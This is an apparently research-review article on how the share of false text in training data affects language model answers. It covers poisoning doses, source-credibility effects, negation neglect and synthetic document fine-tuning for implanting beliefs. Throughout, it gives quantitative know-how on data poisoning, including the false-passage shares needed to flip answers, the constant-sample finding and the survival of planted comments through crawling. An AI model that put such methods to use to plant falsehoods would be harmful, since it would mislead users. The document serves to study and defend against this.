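| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 90% |

Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the majority's share, so the model repeats a falsehood less often if a minority of texts assert it and more often if most do. The formula doesn't apply directly to longer answers, because temperature acts on every token and the outcome depends on where the competing answers diverge.

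### Whether training favours the truth at equal frequency

If a model simply copied the frequencies in its training text, a true claim would have no advantage over an equally common false one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. The errors were random in one version of the training text, while in another, every error in a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

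The largest model, with 86 million weights, modestly favored the truth when errors were random, giving the correct solution 59.0% of the probability shared between it and every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. It showed no preference for the truth over the consistent false rule, where the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions were equally long. Three smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case.

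Predictable errors also did better in larger models, with between 418 million and about 3 billion weights. When a model could learn which error went with which problem, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43%, although the model still gave it more probability than the error in the training text. But consistent errors did not always do better. With a different false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-weight model, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

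Comparing each correct solution with only one possible error makes the models look much better at finding the truth than they are. When Krestnikov made this comparison using the error in the training text, the 86-million-weight model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. Most of that advantage arises because the probability of an error is split among several forms. If an error can take four forms, a model that has learned only that half the solutions are wrong will assign a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.125 to each error, so it will prefer the correct solution in every pair. Krestnikov had earlier read such results as evidence that models prefer true claims because those are easier to compress, but withdrew that argument after finding the problem.

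This is a single-author preprint on very small models, and maths may favour true answers because a model can learn a procedure for multiplying two numbers. The nine-point advantage over random errors may be smaller, or absent, for facts that no procedure can produce, such as a stranger's birthplace.

### Words that merely appear together

The share q counts assertions, but texts can also mention two names together without asserting anything about them. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied whether models mistake such co-occurrence for a fact. They gave four GPT-Neo and GPT-J models the start of simple factual sentences, such as "The capital of Canada is", and checked the next word. They also counted how many documents in the Pile, the models' training data, contained both the subject and each possible answer.

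GPT-J, the largest of the four models at 6 billion weights, gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit, the correct answer, in only 19. GPT-J also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia, the correct answer, in 1,744. Presumably few of those 5,167 documents contained the claim that Google owned Bell Labs, so a model can produce a false claim that hardly any of its sources make.

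In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. The figure was 95% for facts whose right answer almost never appeared with the subject. Kang and Choi call this co-occurrence bias. The 95% is limited evidence of bias, because almost any common word will appear with the subject more often than an answer whose count is near zero. They don't report how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would have done so. Better evidence is that, for these rare facts, the words GPT-J chose appeared on average in 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, compared with 1% for the right answers.

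Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the truth. In Kang and Choi's tests, choosing the candidate that appeared most often with the subject gave the right answer about 60% of the time when all the candidates were of the right type, matching GPT-J. Fine-tuning on the correct answers raised overall accuracy but did not remove the models' bias towards answers that often appeared with the subject. They still had trouble learning facts that were rare in the Pile, even when the fine-tuning data stated them outright. Kang and Choi also tried leaving out up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose answers appeared most often with their subjects. This helped the models memorise more of the rare facts they trained on, but they did no better on rare facts outside the fine-tuning data.

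### How the question selects among sources

Texts that disagree about a claim usually differ in other ways too, such as style. Suppose that, of 1,000 texts about hockey, 200 are forum posts and 800 are encyclopedia entries. If 160 of the posts and 40 of the entries say "ball", then the share is 20% overall, but 80% among the posts and 5% among the entries. A model that can tell the two styles apart will lower its loss by learning both proportions. It will give "ball" a probability of about 80% after a question written like a forum post and about 5% after one written like an encyclopedia entry, so two users can get opposite answers from the same model without any change in its weights.

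*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early paper on the general problem, used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model's training text makes likely, such as common misconceptions. It argued that larger models would not avoid them simply by predicting that text better.

A more recent experiment shows how much the form of the question can matter. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When they compared the true and false capitals as endings to similar sentences, the models preferred the false one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

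They then used the same models in a guessing game, in which a fixed program tried to identify a country's capital among eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program chose the city that best fitted the answers and could correct for one wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct comparisons, but its answers led the program to the false capital in only 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% for a copy trained in the same way on true statements. Across the eight models, training on false statements raised this rate by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

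Those figures understate the damage done by the false statements. In the game, if some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, they can lead the program to a third city. Gemma-2-9B's answers led to the false capital 10.3 points more often after false training than after true training, but its overall accuracy fell by 26.4 points.

### Learned trust in sources

A model could also learn that some sources are more reliable than others. In pretraining text, an article on a reputable site is likely to agree with many other documents, while an anonymous post may not. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tests whether ordinary training can teach a model to use such cues about reliability.

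The researchers took 4,000 famous people and replaced many of their names with random strings. One document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while other documents contained questions about "xyz", such as what this person did, with the answer "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training text, and those with the unreliable tag never did. Because the tags were meaningless strings, the model could learn which one was reliable only by comparing documents.

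The researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on this material, then trained it on definitions of new names, this time without questions and answers. These definitions were correct whichever tag they had. When asked about the new names, the model answered more accurately for those whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both sets of definitions equally well, so the difference was in how much it used them to answer questions. The result held across 20 repetitions, though the paper describes the differences as small.

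A source's good record can also lead a model to adopt its false claims. A further test used tags that were not fully reliable. When the more reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model adopted that tag's false definitions more than the other tag's true ones. When the tags did not indicate which definitions were true, the model relied on whether a definition was consistent with the answers in other documents. Consistency with other text can therefore protect a model from an isolated falsehood, but it would not protect against false documents that support one another.

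It is unclear why this happens. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that training on reliably tagged definitions moves the weights in directions that also improve answers to related questions. They found some support for this when they compared the updates, but did not show that it causes the effect. It is also unclear why the model, when asked directly for the person behind a name, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

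The effect may be stronger or weaker in commercial pretraining. It was stronger in larger models, first becoming noticeable at about a billion weights, which suggests it could matter more in today's systems. But it weakened as batches grew and almost vanished when each update used nearly all of the data. Commercial pretraining uses large batches, though each is a tiny part of the corpus, so it is hard to say whether batch size would offset the influence of model size.

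Studies of pretraining with source labels give some indirect evidence. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) put each document's web address in front of its text and found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without the addresses. Labels for quality or broad topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other labels could also speed up training if they were detailed enough.

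*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests two possible reasons. Models may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or the labels may help them organise the training text without teaching them which sources are good. The paper found that detailed topic labels worked about as well as web addresses, which is consistent with the second explanation. All three studies measured how efficiently models learned, not which claim they adopted when sources conflicted.

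### Repetition against credibility

When a poor source repeats a claim, the repetition favors the claim, but the source's low credibility counts against it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests which has more influence in 13 open models. The conflicting claims appeared in the context window and the models' weights stayed fixed, so the study tested how models choose between claims in the text they are reading.

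Researchers gave each of 13 models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation and asked which was right about a detail on which they differed, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not know the answer from training. The researchers then added a source to each table to measure how much the source alone changed the probability of each answer. The models tended to favour government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users.

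The researchers then showed the social media user's table twice and the government's table once. All 13 models switched to the social media version. The second copy shifted their preference by an average of 30 percentage points, although it came from the same user and added no evidence. When the two copies came from different users, the shift was 34 points. But when a single table listed both users as sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of users given as sources.

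Telling models to consider the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Training a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could favour a trusted source over consistency with other documents, while in these models repetition can override a trusted source. The results are compatible because the first effect arose in training and the second from text in the prompt. To find out how many posts outweigh one government page in pretraining, researchers would have to vary both the number of copies and the reliability of the source in the same training text. Evidence from fine-tuning on machine-written documents suggests that markers of credibility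 have little effect in training, too.

### The order of training and later correction

The baseline assumes that the model sees true and false texts in random order. Chang and colleagues found that the effect of each exposure fades, so a model that sees equal numbers of true and false texts could still favour whichever version came later.

A model may also retain information about when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six similar datasets, one after another, and examined its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A simple classifier could predict from these activations, with about 90% accuracy, whether the model had learned about a name early or late. A model could in principle use this information to favour newer claims over older ones, but its presence doesn't show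 that models do so.

After pretraining, developers usually post-train the model by fine-tuning it on good answers or rewarding it for giving them. If every answer in this stage is correct, q is zero for text in that format, and the loss pushes the model towards the truth even if the pretraining text was evenly split. But developers can check only a small fraction of what a model has learned. For the rest, post-training helps only if the model learns a general habit of giving the answer that its internal activations mark as true.

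*Represented but misread* found something similar with statements such as "this city is not in that country". In OLMo 2 and Apertus, two models that had not yet been post-trained, a classifier could perfectly separate true statements from false ones using the models' activations. The models' own answers used this information poorly. On a scale where 0 means the answers don't separate true from false, OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus scored −0.88, which means Apertus tended to get them backwards. Fine-tuning on example answers fixed the problem in both models. But training text presumably agrees about which country most cities are in, so the result doesn't show that post-training can settle a claim on which sources disagree.

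### Denials, warnings and labels

The same study suggests why the two models went wrong before post-training. A classifier trained on simple positive statements got the negated ones backwards, as though it detected only whether the city and country matched and ignored the "not". If training treats denials similarly, an article that debunks a claim could help teach the model that claim.

The training objective gives some reason to expect this. Training a model on the sentence "It is a myth that hockey players hit a ball" makes "ball" more probable after the words that precede it. The model uses much of the same computation to continue "Hockey players hit a", so some of the increase is likely to carry over to the plain statement. Moving the warning to the end doesn't solve the problem, because a model predicts each token only from the ones before it. Training still makes "ball" more probable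 when "which is false" comes after it.

Several experiments have found that warnings in training data do little. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, reports that models fine-tuned on documents labelled as fictional at the start and end still come to believe the core claims, an effect known as Negation Neglect. In *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), models fine-tuned on insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on it without warnings. This second result concerns what a model writes, not whether it would call the code safe.

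*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested training documents that each began with a disclaimer saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The models easily spotted the disclaimer when asked whether such documents were trustworthy, but it weakened the implanted belief only for the most outlandish claims. Telling a model to pretend that the content was true could stop it from adopting the claim, but only when the training text was a chat.

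Negation sometimes affects what a model learns. In a small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, definitions said that a name "is" or "is not" a certain person. The model took in the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked who the person was, but not when asked about details such as the person's country.

How a model treats denials can greatly change the false claim's share, q. Suppose 500 texts state the truth, 200 assert the falsehood, and 300 deny the falsehood without saying what is true. If the model ignored the denials, q would be 200 out of 700, or 29%. If it learned from each denial as if it were an assertion, q would be 500 out of 1,000, or 50%. The real effect probably lies in between and depends on the wording, so a count of pages that mention a claim is of little use unless it separates assertions from denials.

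### Slanted framing

Many disputes have no single true answer. Suppose that 60% of news articles about a new road lead with shorter journeys, 40% lead with lost farmland, and all are accurate. The same derivation applies, so a model that copies its sources will give the first framing a probability of 60%. But if the software always picks the likelier option, every user will get a one-sided account that leads with shorter journeys, even though the model's probabilities match the balance of its sources exactly.

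Whether that account is skewed depends on the reference point, which could be press coverage, a survey of local people, an expert assessment or an equal split. If 45% of residents cared most about journey times, a model that led with journey times 55% of the time would favour the road more than residents do but less than the press does. A study of drift can avoid choosing a reference point by comparing the model's answers before and after exposure. But that shows only that the answers have changed, and the change may have brought them closer to the residents' view.

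The log-likelihood preference needs a similar adjustment. For two framings, a value below zero means only that one is more probable than the other, and treating zero as neutral makes equal probability the standard.

Real misinformation often mixes false claims with slant. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

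The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text, and asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts said in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after unrelated text. Thirteen of the 15 answered requests that did not mention arson. The three training runs on the misleading posts produced 2, 5 and 8 such answers out of 12, so the exact rate is uncertain.

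The corrected posts had much less of this effect, which suggests that rewriting a false statement can work better than attaching a warning to it. The models also repeated the claim about arrests more reliably than the figure of 183, which they often left out. In a further test, the researchers varied the count and the wording separately. The misleading wording still led models to claim arson arrests when the posts gave the correct count of 24, an error that a check for the false number alone would have missed.

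The police figures can show whether the arrest claim is true, but not how much of a briefing about the fires should concern arson. A model could describe the 24 charges accurately and still give them more space than the drought. Researchers could judge whether that emphasis is skewed only against a separate standard, such as the share of the burnt area that investigators traced to deliberately lit fires.

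## How much false text it takes to change an answer

If a model copies the proportions of its training text, a false claim found in 10% of the texts about a fact should get about 10% of the probability. Churina and colleagues tested this by mixing true and false texts in known proportions, in the experiment that taught a model to call a hockey puck a ball. Tian and Rizoiu later ran a better-controlled experiment on larger models, but tested fewer proportions.

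### Fifty-two facts at four doses

Churina and colleagues added questions from mathematics, chemistry and translation to their general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 generated a plausible wrong answer for each fact, and the researchers checked these by hand. For example, the fastest animal became the tiger instead of the cheetah, and gold's atomic number became 78 instead of 79. The full collection covers 212 subjects, but the researchers trained on only 52 because they had limited computing power.

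Each run trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5, 1.5, 3 or 7 billion weights, making one pass of about 12,000 steps through the text. False passages made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the training text, depending on the run, and the rest stated the truth. If each of the four slots in a step held one passage, a model read about 920 passages on each fact.

When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and to more than 55% when 90% or 100% were, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Churina and colleagues write in their abstract that poisoning of 50–100% flips over 55% of responses, but their detailed results support that only for 90% and 100%.

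For most doses of false text, 25–35% of answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one. Because this share stayed fairly steady, Churina and colleagues conclude that repetition replaces one belief with another rather than making the model unsure. The category is too mixed to support that conclusion, because it includes malformed answers as well as hesitant ones. For example, one model answered the hockey question with "The answer is 42" before any training on false text.

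### Do the answers follow the proportions?

Leaving out the ambiguous answers makes the comparison with the baseline of copied proportions fairer. The table also gives the 3-billion-weight model's average log-likelihood preference at the end of training. If the model copied the proportions, this preference would be ln((1 − q)/q), where q is the false share.

| False share of text | False share of clear answers | Baseline, if answers are sampled | Average preference, 3B model | Baseline preference |
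|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7–14% | 10% | +3 to +4 | +2.2 |
| 50% | 36–51% | 50% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% | at least 73% | 90% | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| 100% | at least 73% | 100% | −7.3 | no lower limit |

The stated answers fit the baseline fairly well. They depart from it most clearly at 100%, where the baseline predicts no correct answers, but up to a fifth of all answers may have been correct. Presumably the models retained some of what they learned in pretraining despite hundreds of contradictions.

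The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different process could produce similar figures. A model that always gives its more likely answer should go from almost no false answers at 10% false text to almost all false answers at 90%. But if training changed the model's answers on some facts more than others, or affected some question formats more, the overall share of false answers would rise gradually even for such a model.

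The preferences are more extreme than the baseline at both 10% and 90%. Differences between facts could explain this. If a model gave the false answer a probability of 99.99% for half the facts and 80% for the other half, the average probability would be 90%, as the baseline predicts, but the average preference would be −5.3.

The result at 50% is harder to explain, because the model's probabilities favoured the false answers on average, while its stated answers were true about as often as they were false, or more often. The comparison of probabilities also uses only the first token of each answer. Qwen2.5 reads numbers digit by digit, so this comparison cannot distinguish 79 from 78, or 1918 from 1922.

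Tian and Rizoiu's experiment on capital cities is a cleaner test. They held the number of true statements about each country at 465 and added either 500 or 1,000 false ones, making about 52% or 68% of the statements false. The baseline predicts a near tie at 52% and a clear preference for the false capital at 68%. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, each preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases with 500 false statements and in none with 1,000.

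The sizes of the preferences also fit. In the smaller model, at the lower dose, the average preference per token was +0.15 for facts where the model still preferred the truth and −0.30 for the others. Copying the proportions exactly would give a preference of −0.07.

Larger models were no more resistant at the higher dose. Even the biggest one Tian and Rizoiu tested, which has 48 billion weights and uses about 3 billion at a time, almost always preferred the false capital. They tested the lower dose only on the two small models, so their results do not show whether a large model would be more resistant near an even split.

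### Gradual exposure and sudden flips

Churina and colleagues also tracked their models during training. They report that the share of wrong preferences barely changed for long periods before the models shifted rapidly to the false answer. When all the passages were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 77 passages per fact. They equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but at their figure of 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million. They suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level, then quickly becomes dominant.

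Their results could arise without a critical level. They count a fact as flipped when the model's preference for it falls below zero, so the number of flipped facts can jump even if every preference changes at a steady pace.

Suppose a model's preferences for ten facts start at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and each false passage about a fact lowers the preference for it by 0.1. The model's answer on the weakest fact flips just after the 10th passage about it, the next just after the 20th, and the strongest just after the 100th. Each answer flips suddenly, but the share of flipped answers rises by ten percentage points for every ten passages per fact, so the change looks gradual on a graph.

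Now suppose all ten facts start between 5.0 and 5.9. None has flipped after 50 passages each, and all have flipped after 60. On the graph, the number of flipped facts stays flat for a long time and then jumps, although each preference fell at the same rate as before. A jump shows that many facts crossed zero at about the same time, not that any of them changed abruptly.

Widely spaced tests can also make a gradual change look sudden. Churina and colleagues tested their models after every tenth of the training run, or about every 1,200 steps, with some extra tests early on and around the first flip. A model reads about 90 passages on each fact in 1,200 steps, so a change spread over dozens of passages can happen entirely between two tests.

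The reported average preferences look smoother than the flips. With only false passages, the 3-billion-weight model's preference was +0.5 after 100 steps, −4.8 after 1,161 and −7.3 at the end. It fell quickly at first and then slowly, with no sign of a delay before the main change. At a dose of 50%, it was −0.6 halfway through training and −1.5 at the end. Averages taken at only three points per run would hide any sudden changes in the preference on individual facts.

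Some facts seem to have flipped long before the visible shift. After 100 steps, when it had read about eight passages per fact, a 7-billion-weight model answered that 5 × 6 is 25. It is unlikely to have started with that answer. A smaller model, trained on an even mix, named the *Lusitania* as the supposedly unsinkable ship lost on its maiden voyage in 1912, but it may have been wrong about the ship from the start.

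A model can still prefer the true answer after false text has greatly weakened that preference. Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model still preferred the true capital for some countries after 500 false statements, but its preference for those capitals had fallen 99%, from 18.4 to 0.15 per token. In 63 rounds of their guessing game, the model's answers had come to point to the false capital instead of the true one, and 26 of those rounds involved these same countries. Checking only which capital the model preferred would have missed the change in all of them.

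In three of the model families they tested, a model sometimes wrote the false capital even though it gave the true one a higher score. They found no case of the reverse. Churina and colleagues' results at 50% show the opposite mismatch, so researchers cannot assume that either the written answer or the score will always change first.

A real jump could still happen in other settings, such as the competition for limited capacity that Gu and colleagues studied, but 52 facts are too few to cause a jump that way.

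### Where the change appears inside the model

A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights processes text in 36 layers. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which each layer updates. The model turns the hidden state after the last layer into probabilities for the next token. Churina and colleagues applied this final step to the hidden states after each earlier layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. This technique is called the logit lens.

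At doses of 50% and above, the preference for false answers appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. On the question about the fastest animal, a model late in training on false text still favoured "cheetah" through about the first 26 layers. Its preference for that answer dropped below zero at about layer 28 and reached −11.5 at the final layer, compared with +4.5 for the same model early in training. Churina and colleagues infer that the model retrieves the right answer but loses it in later layers.

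The evidence for that reading is weak. They count a strong preference for "cheetah" at layer 0 as a sign of correct knowledge, but the hidden state there contains only the last token of the prompt. Later layers bring in the rest of the question, so the preference at layer 0 cannot be a response to a question about animals.

The cheetah example also doesn't represent the other facts well. Averaged over all 52 facts, the preference in the middle layers was close to zero even after only 100 steps of false training. The logit lens may not work on those layers, in which case it cannot show that they preserve the truth. A separate comparison of hidden states before and after poisoning found large changes in both the earliest and the last layers.

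Activation patching is a more direct test because it changes the model's computation. The researchers asked a clean model and a poisoned one the same question, copied the clean model's hidden state at one layer into the poisoned model, and let the remaining layers run. They counted a fact as rescued if the patch raised the poisoned model's preference from below zero to zero or above.

Patching recovered up to 56.8% of the facts. It worked best at layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19 to 24 of the half-billion-parameter model. These layers are close to the output in both models. Replacing three neighbouring layers at once was not consistently better than replacing the best single layer. The more strongly a poisoned model preferred a false answer, the less patching raised its preference for the true answer.

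Patching near the output would probably look effective no matter where the model stored the falsehood. Replacing the poisoned hidden state with the clean one in the last layer leaves almost none of the poisoned model to run, so the result should be close to the clean model's answer. It is odd, then, that the rescue rate was not much higher. Perhaps the clean model also preferred some of the false answers, or training had changed the weights that turn the last hidden state into probabilities.

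Churina and colleagues also switched off attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, one at a time. In the 3-billion-weight model, the few heads with large effects were mostly in the later layers, but in the half-billion-weight model some were as early as layer 1. Together, these tests show that late layers help to express the false answer, but not that the model still stores the true answer intact in earlier layers.

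### Effects on other tasks and languages

To test whether the models had learned more than a substitute word, the researchers gave each poisoned model a question and the model's own false answer, then asked it to explain the answer. Early in training, the explanations were fluent. For example, a model that put helium's atomic number at 4 wrote that helium has four protons. But a model may invent a justification for any answer a prompt presents as correct. The researchers would need to give unpoisoned models the same false answers to measure how much of this came from training.

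After about 1,000 steps, the models still gave the false answers but often failed to explain them. When asked why Marseille was the capital of France, one model wrote a post about planning a long weekend there. Much of the training text was social media and forum posts, so the model had probably picked up their style along with their claims.

Churina and colleagues' clean control suggested that further training lowers HellaSwag scores even without false text, and the results at the four doses of false text also suggest this. The 3-billion-weight model's score fell from 0.53 before training to a low of between 0.35 and 0.36 at every dose, so a tenfold increase in false text made almost no difference. The reported effect sizes, one as large as −45, are also misleading because Churina and colleagues treat successive versions of a single model as independent results.

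They also found that, surprisingly, the 7-billion-weight model improved on a logic test after training, from 0.47 to between 0.73 and 0.81. They suggest that poisoning reduced interference from the model's knowledge of the world. A simpler possibility is that its first score was measured incorrectly, since the 3-billion-weight model scored 0.86 before training and the larger model should not have been so far behind. After training, the two models had similar scores.

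Tian and Rizoiu's controls support the simpler account of general damage. They tested a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Training on false capitals lowered its score by 4.4 percentage points, only 0.3 points more than training on true ones. In another pair of runs, on statements about the spleen, training on the false version lowered the score by 8.0 points, and only 0.2 points of that loss were specific to the false version. Most of the loss came from further training on a narrow set of sentences, whether or not they were true.

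Falsehoods a model has learned in training are hard to spot with general tests, which contain few questions on any particular claim. In Churina and colleagues' study, scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, changed little even in models that gave dozens of false answers about their training facts.

The false answers carried over only partly into Russian. Churina and colleagues asked about the same facts in both languages, and correct answers became less common in each. In English, false answers replaced them, while in Russian the models gave more answers that matched neither version. The false claim may have weakened the true one without fully replacing it. Training on thousands of short English passages may also have made the models worse at answering in Russian, and the clean control can't rule this out because it did not include Russian questions.

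### From laboratory ratios to real training data

The study's main limitation is that its training text contained only passages about the 52 facts. The poison ratio is therefore the false share of what a model reads about a fact, not of a whole realistic corpus. Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens contains 10,000 passages about a fact, each 250 tokens long, and 3,000 of them are false. Then 30% of the text about that fact is false, but the false passages make up only 0.000075% of the corpus.

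Confusing these shares can make results seem to conflict. Alber and colleagues planted false medical text in a popular training dataset for a *Nature Medicine* study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the affected models.

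That percentage is much smaller than the doses in the 52-fact experiment, but 0.001% of a trillion tokens is still ten million tokens, or 40,000 passages of 250 tokens each. Churina and colleagues' entire training run covered about 12 million tokens. If a medical topic had 10,000 accurate passages, 40,000 false ones would make up 80% of the text on it, but if it had a million, they would make up less than 4%. It is therefore hard to judge how easily a claim spreads from its percentage of the whole corpus without also knowing how much accurate text covers the same topic.

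According to Tian and Rizoiu, Alber and colleagues had clinicians judge whether each passage was harmful without knowing which model had written it. A model can write more harmful advice without changing its answer on any particular fact, so 0.001% is not a measure of how much false text it takes to change an answer.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch. They made 0.1% of the training data false text, which shifted the models' answers to comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California. That 0.1% came to 100 million tokens for at most 100 comparisons, so the data probably contained far more false text than true text about many of them.

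The number of false documents in the training data may sometimes matter more than their share of it. Souly and colleagues (2025) found this for certain planted behaviours in *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples*, but they did not test factual beliefs.

Facts may behave differently from trigger phrases. If an attacker teaches a model to respond to a meaningless trigger phrase, the attacker's documents are the only text about how to respond to it, however large the corpus is. But a corpus ten times as large will probably contain about ten times as many true statements about the capital of France, so an attacker would need ten times as many false ones to keep the same share.

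Churina and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between the number of false passages and their share of the training text, although they did not design the study for this. After 1,161 steps on false text alone, the 3-billion-weight model had trained on about 89 false passages per fact, and its average preference was −4.8. The copy trained on 10% false text had trained on almost as many by the end of its run, about 87 per fact, but also on some 780 true ones, and its average preference was positive, between +3 and +4. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second model's false passages were spread over a run ten times as long, which left more time to forget each one.

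A small amount of false text can have a large effect when a model knows little about the subject. In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They also tried 25 passages, or 0.44%, in a single run. That model claimed that police had arrested people for arson in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 for the matching run at the higher dose and 1 of 12 for each control. One run cannot establish a dose response, and the test says little about well-known facts. (The main text of the paper describes the model as Qwen3.5, but the appendix identifies it as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.)

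Even these diluted experiments put the false text directly into the training data. On the open web, a planted claim first has to get through crawling, filtering and deduplication. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a way to estimate how much text planted in public comment sections would remain after these steps. They conclude that such attacks are feasible, but that researchers need to estimate how much gets through. Ten thousand false comments could leave thousands of passages in one developer's training data and almost none in another's.

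## How deeply a model holds a claim learned from many documents

Churina and colleagues' poisoned models often gave a false answer and then could not explain it, so some may have learned little more than a substitute word. But a model can also learn a claim well enough to use it in other tasks. If a model says a cake should bake at 450°F (232°C) but still writes recipes at the usual 350°F (177°C), the false claim does limited harm. It does much more harm if the model also uses 450°F in its recipes, oven software and bakery budgets.

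The closest studies of this difference implant false claims on purpose. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, to see how it behaves. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method for this called synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues refined the method and proposed tests of belief depth, which is how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining.

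### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, suggests specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for around $80.

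They also trained the model on invented conversations instead of documents. In one, an assistant helping to plan a baking course calls 450°F the temperature that professional bakers universally recognise, says it gives a dark crust and an even rise, and cites a standard textbook. The conversations worked as well as the documents, as long as the model trained on both the user's words and the assistant's.

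For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model already trained as a chatbot, on each false claim. They used LoRA and the next-token objective from pretraining, and mixed the 40,000 false documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4.

The researchers compared training on many documents with two methods that need less compute. Prompting puts the claim in the context window. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Mechanistic editing directly changes selected weights to replace one stored association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F. The researchers used a recent editing algorithm called AlphaEdit.

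The 24 false claims fell into four classes, based on how strongly they contradict a model's existing knowledge. The cutoff is the date when the model's pretraining text ends.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before cutoff | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports of the real event |
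| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

### Using the claim without being asked about it

In the first group of tests, the researchers never asked about the claim directly. For the cake claim, they asked a model to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked about safety rules for heat in commercial bakeries. The most indirect questions called for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions. For one of these, the model had to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, and that depends on how hot they run.

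A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. Models trained on documents used the false claims, except the egregious ones, in most of these tasks, as did prompted models. Even the gravity claim sometimes affected answers on distant topics, such as one model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

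AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage, though, because it works on short statements that link a subject to an object. The researchers had to split each long description into single sentences to use it, and they found that sentences with enough context to make sense were often too wordy to edit cleanly. The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is bad at implanting a detailed story, but it is weaker evidence about how well AlphaEdit handles a simple edit, such as swapping one temperature for another.

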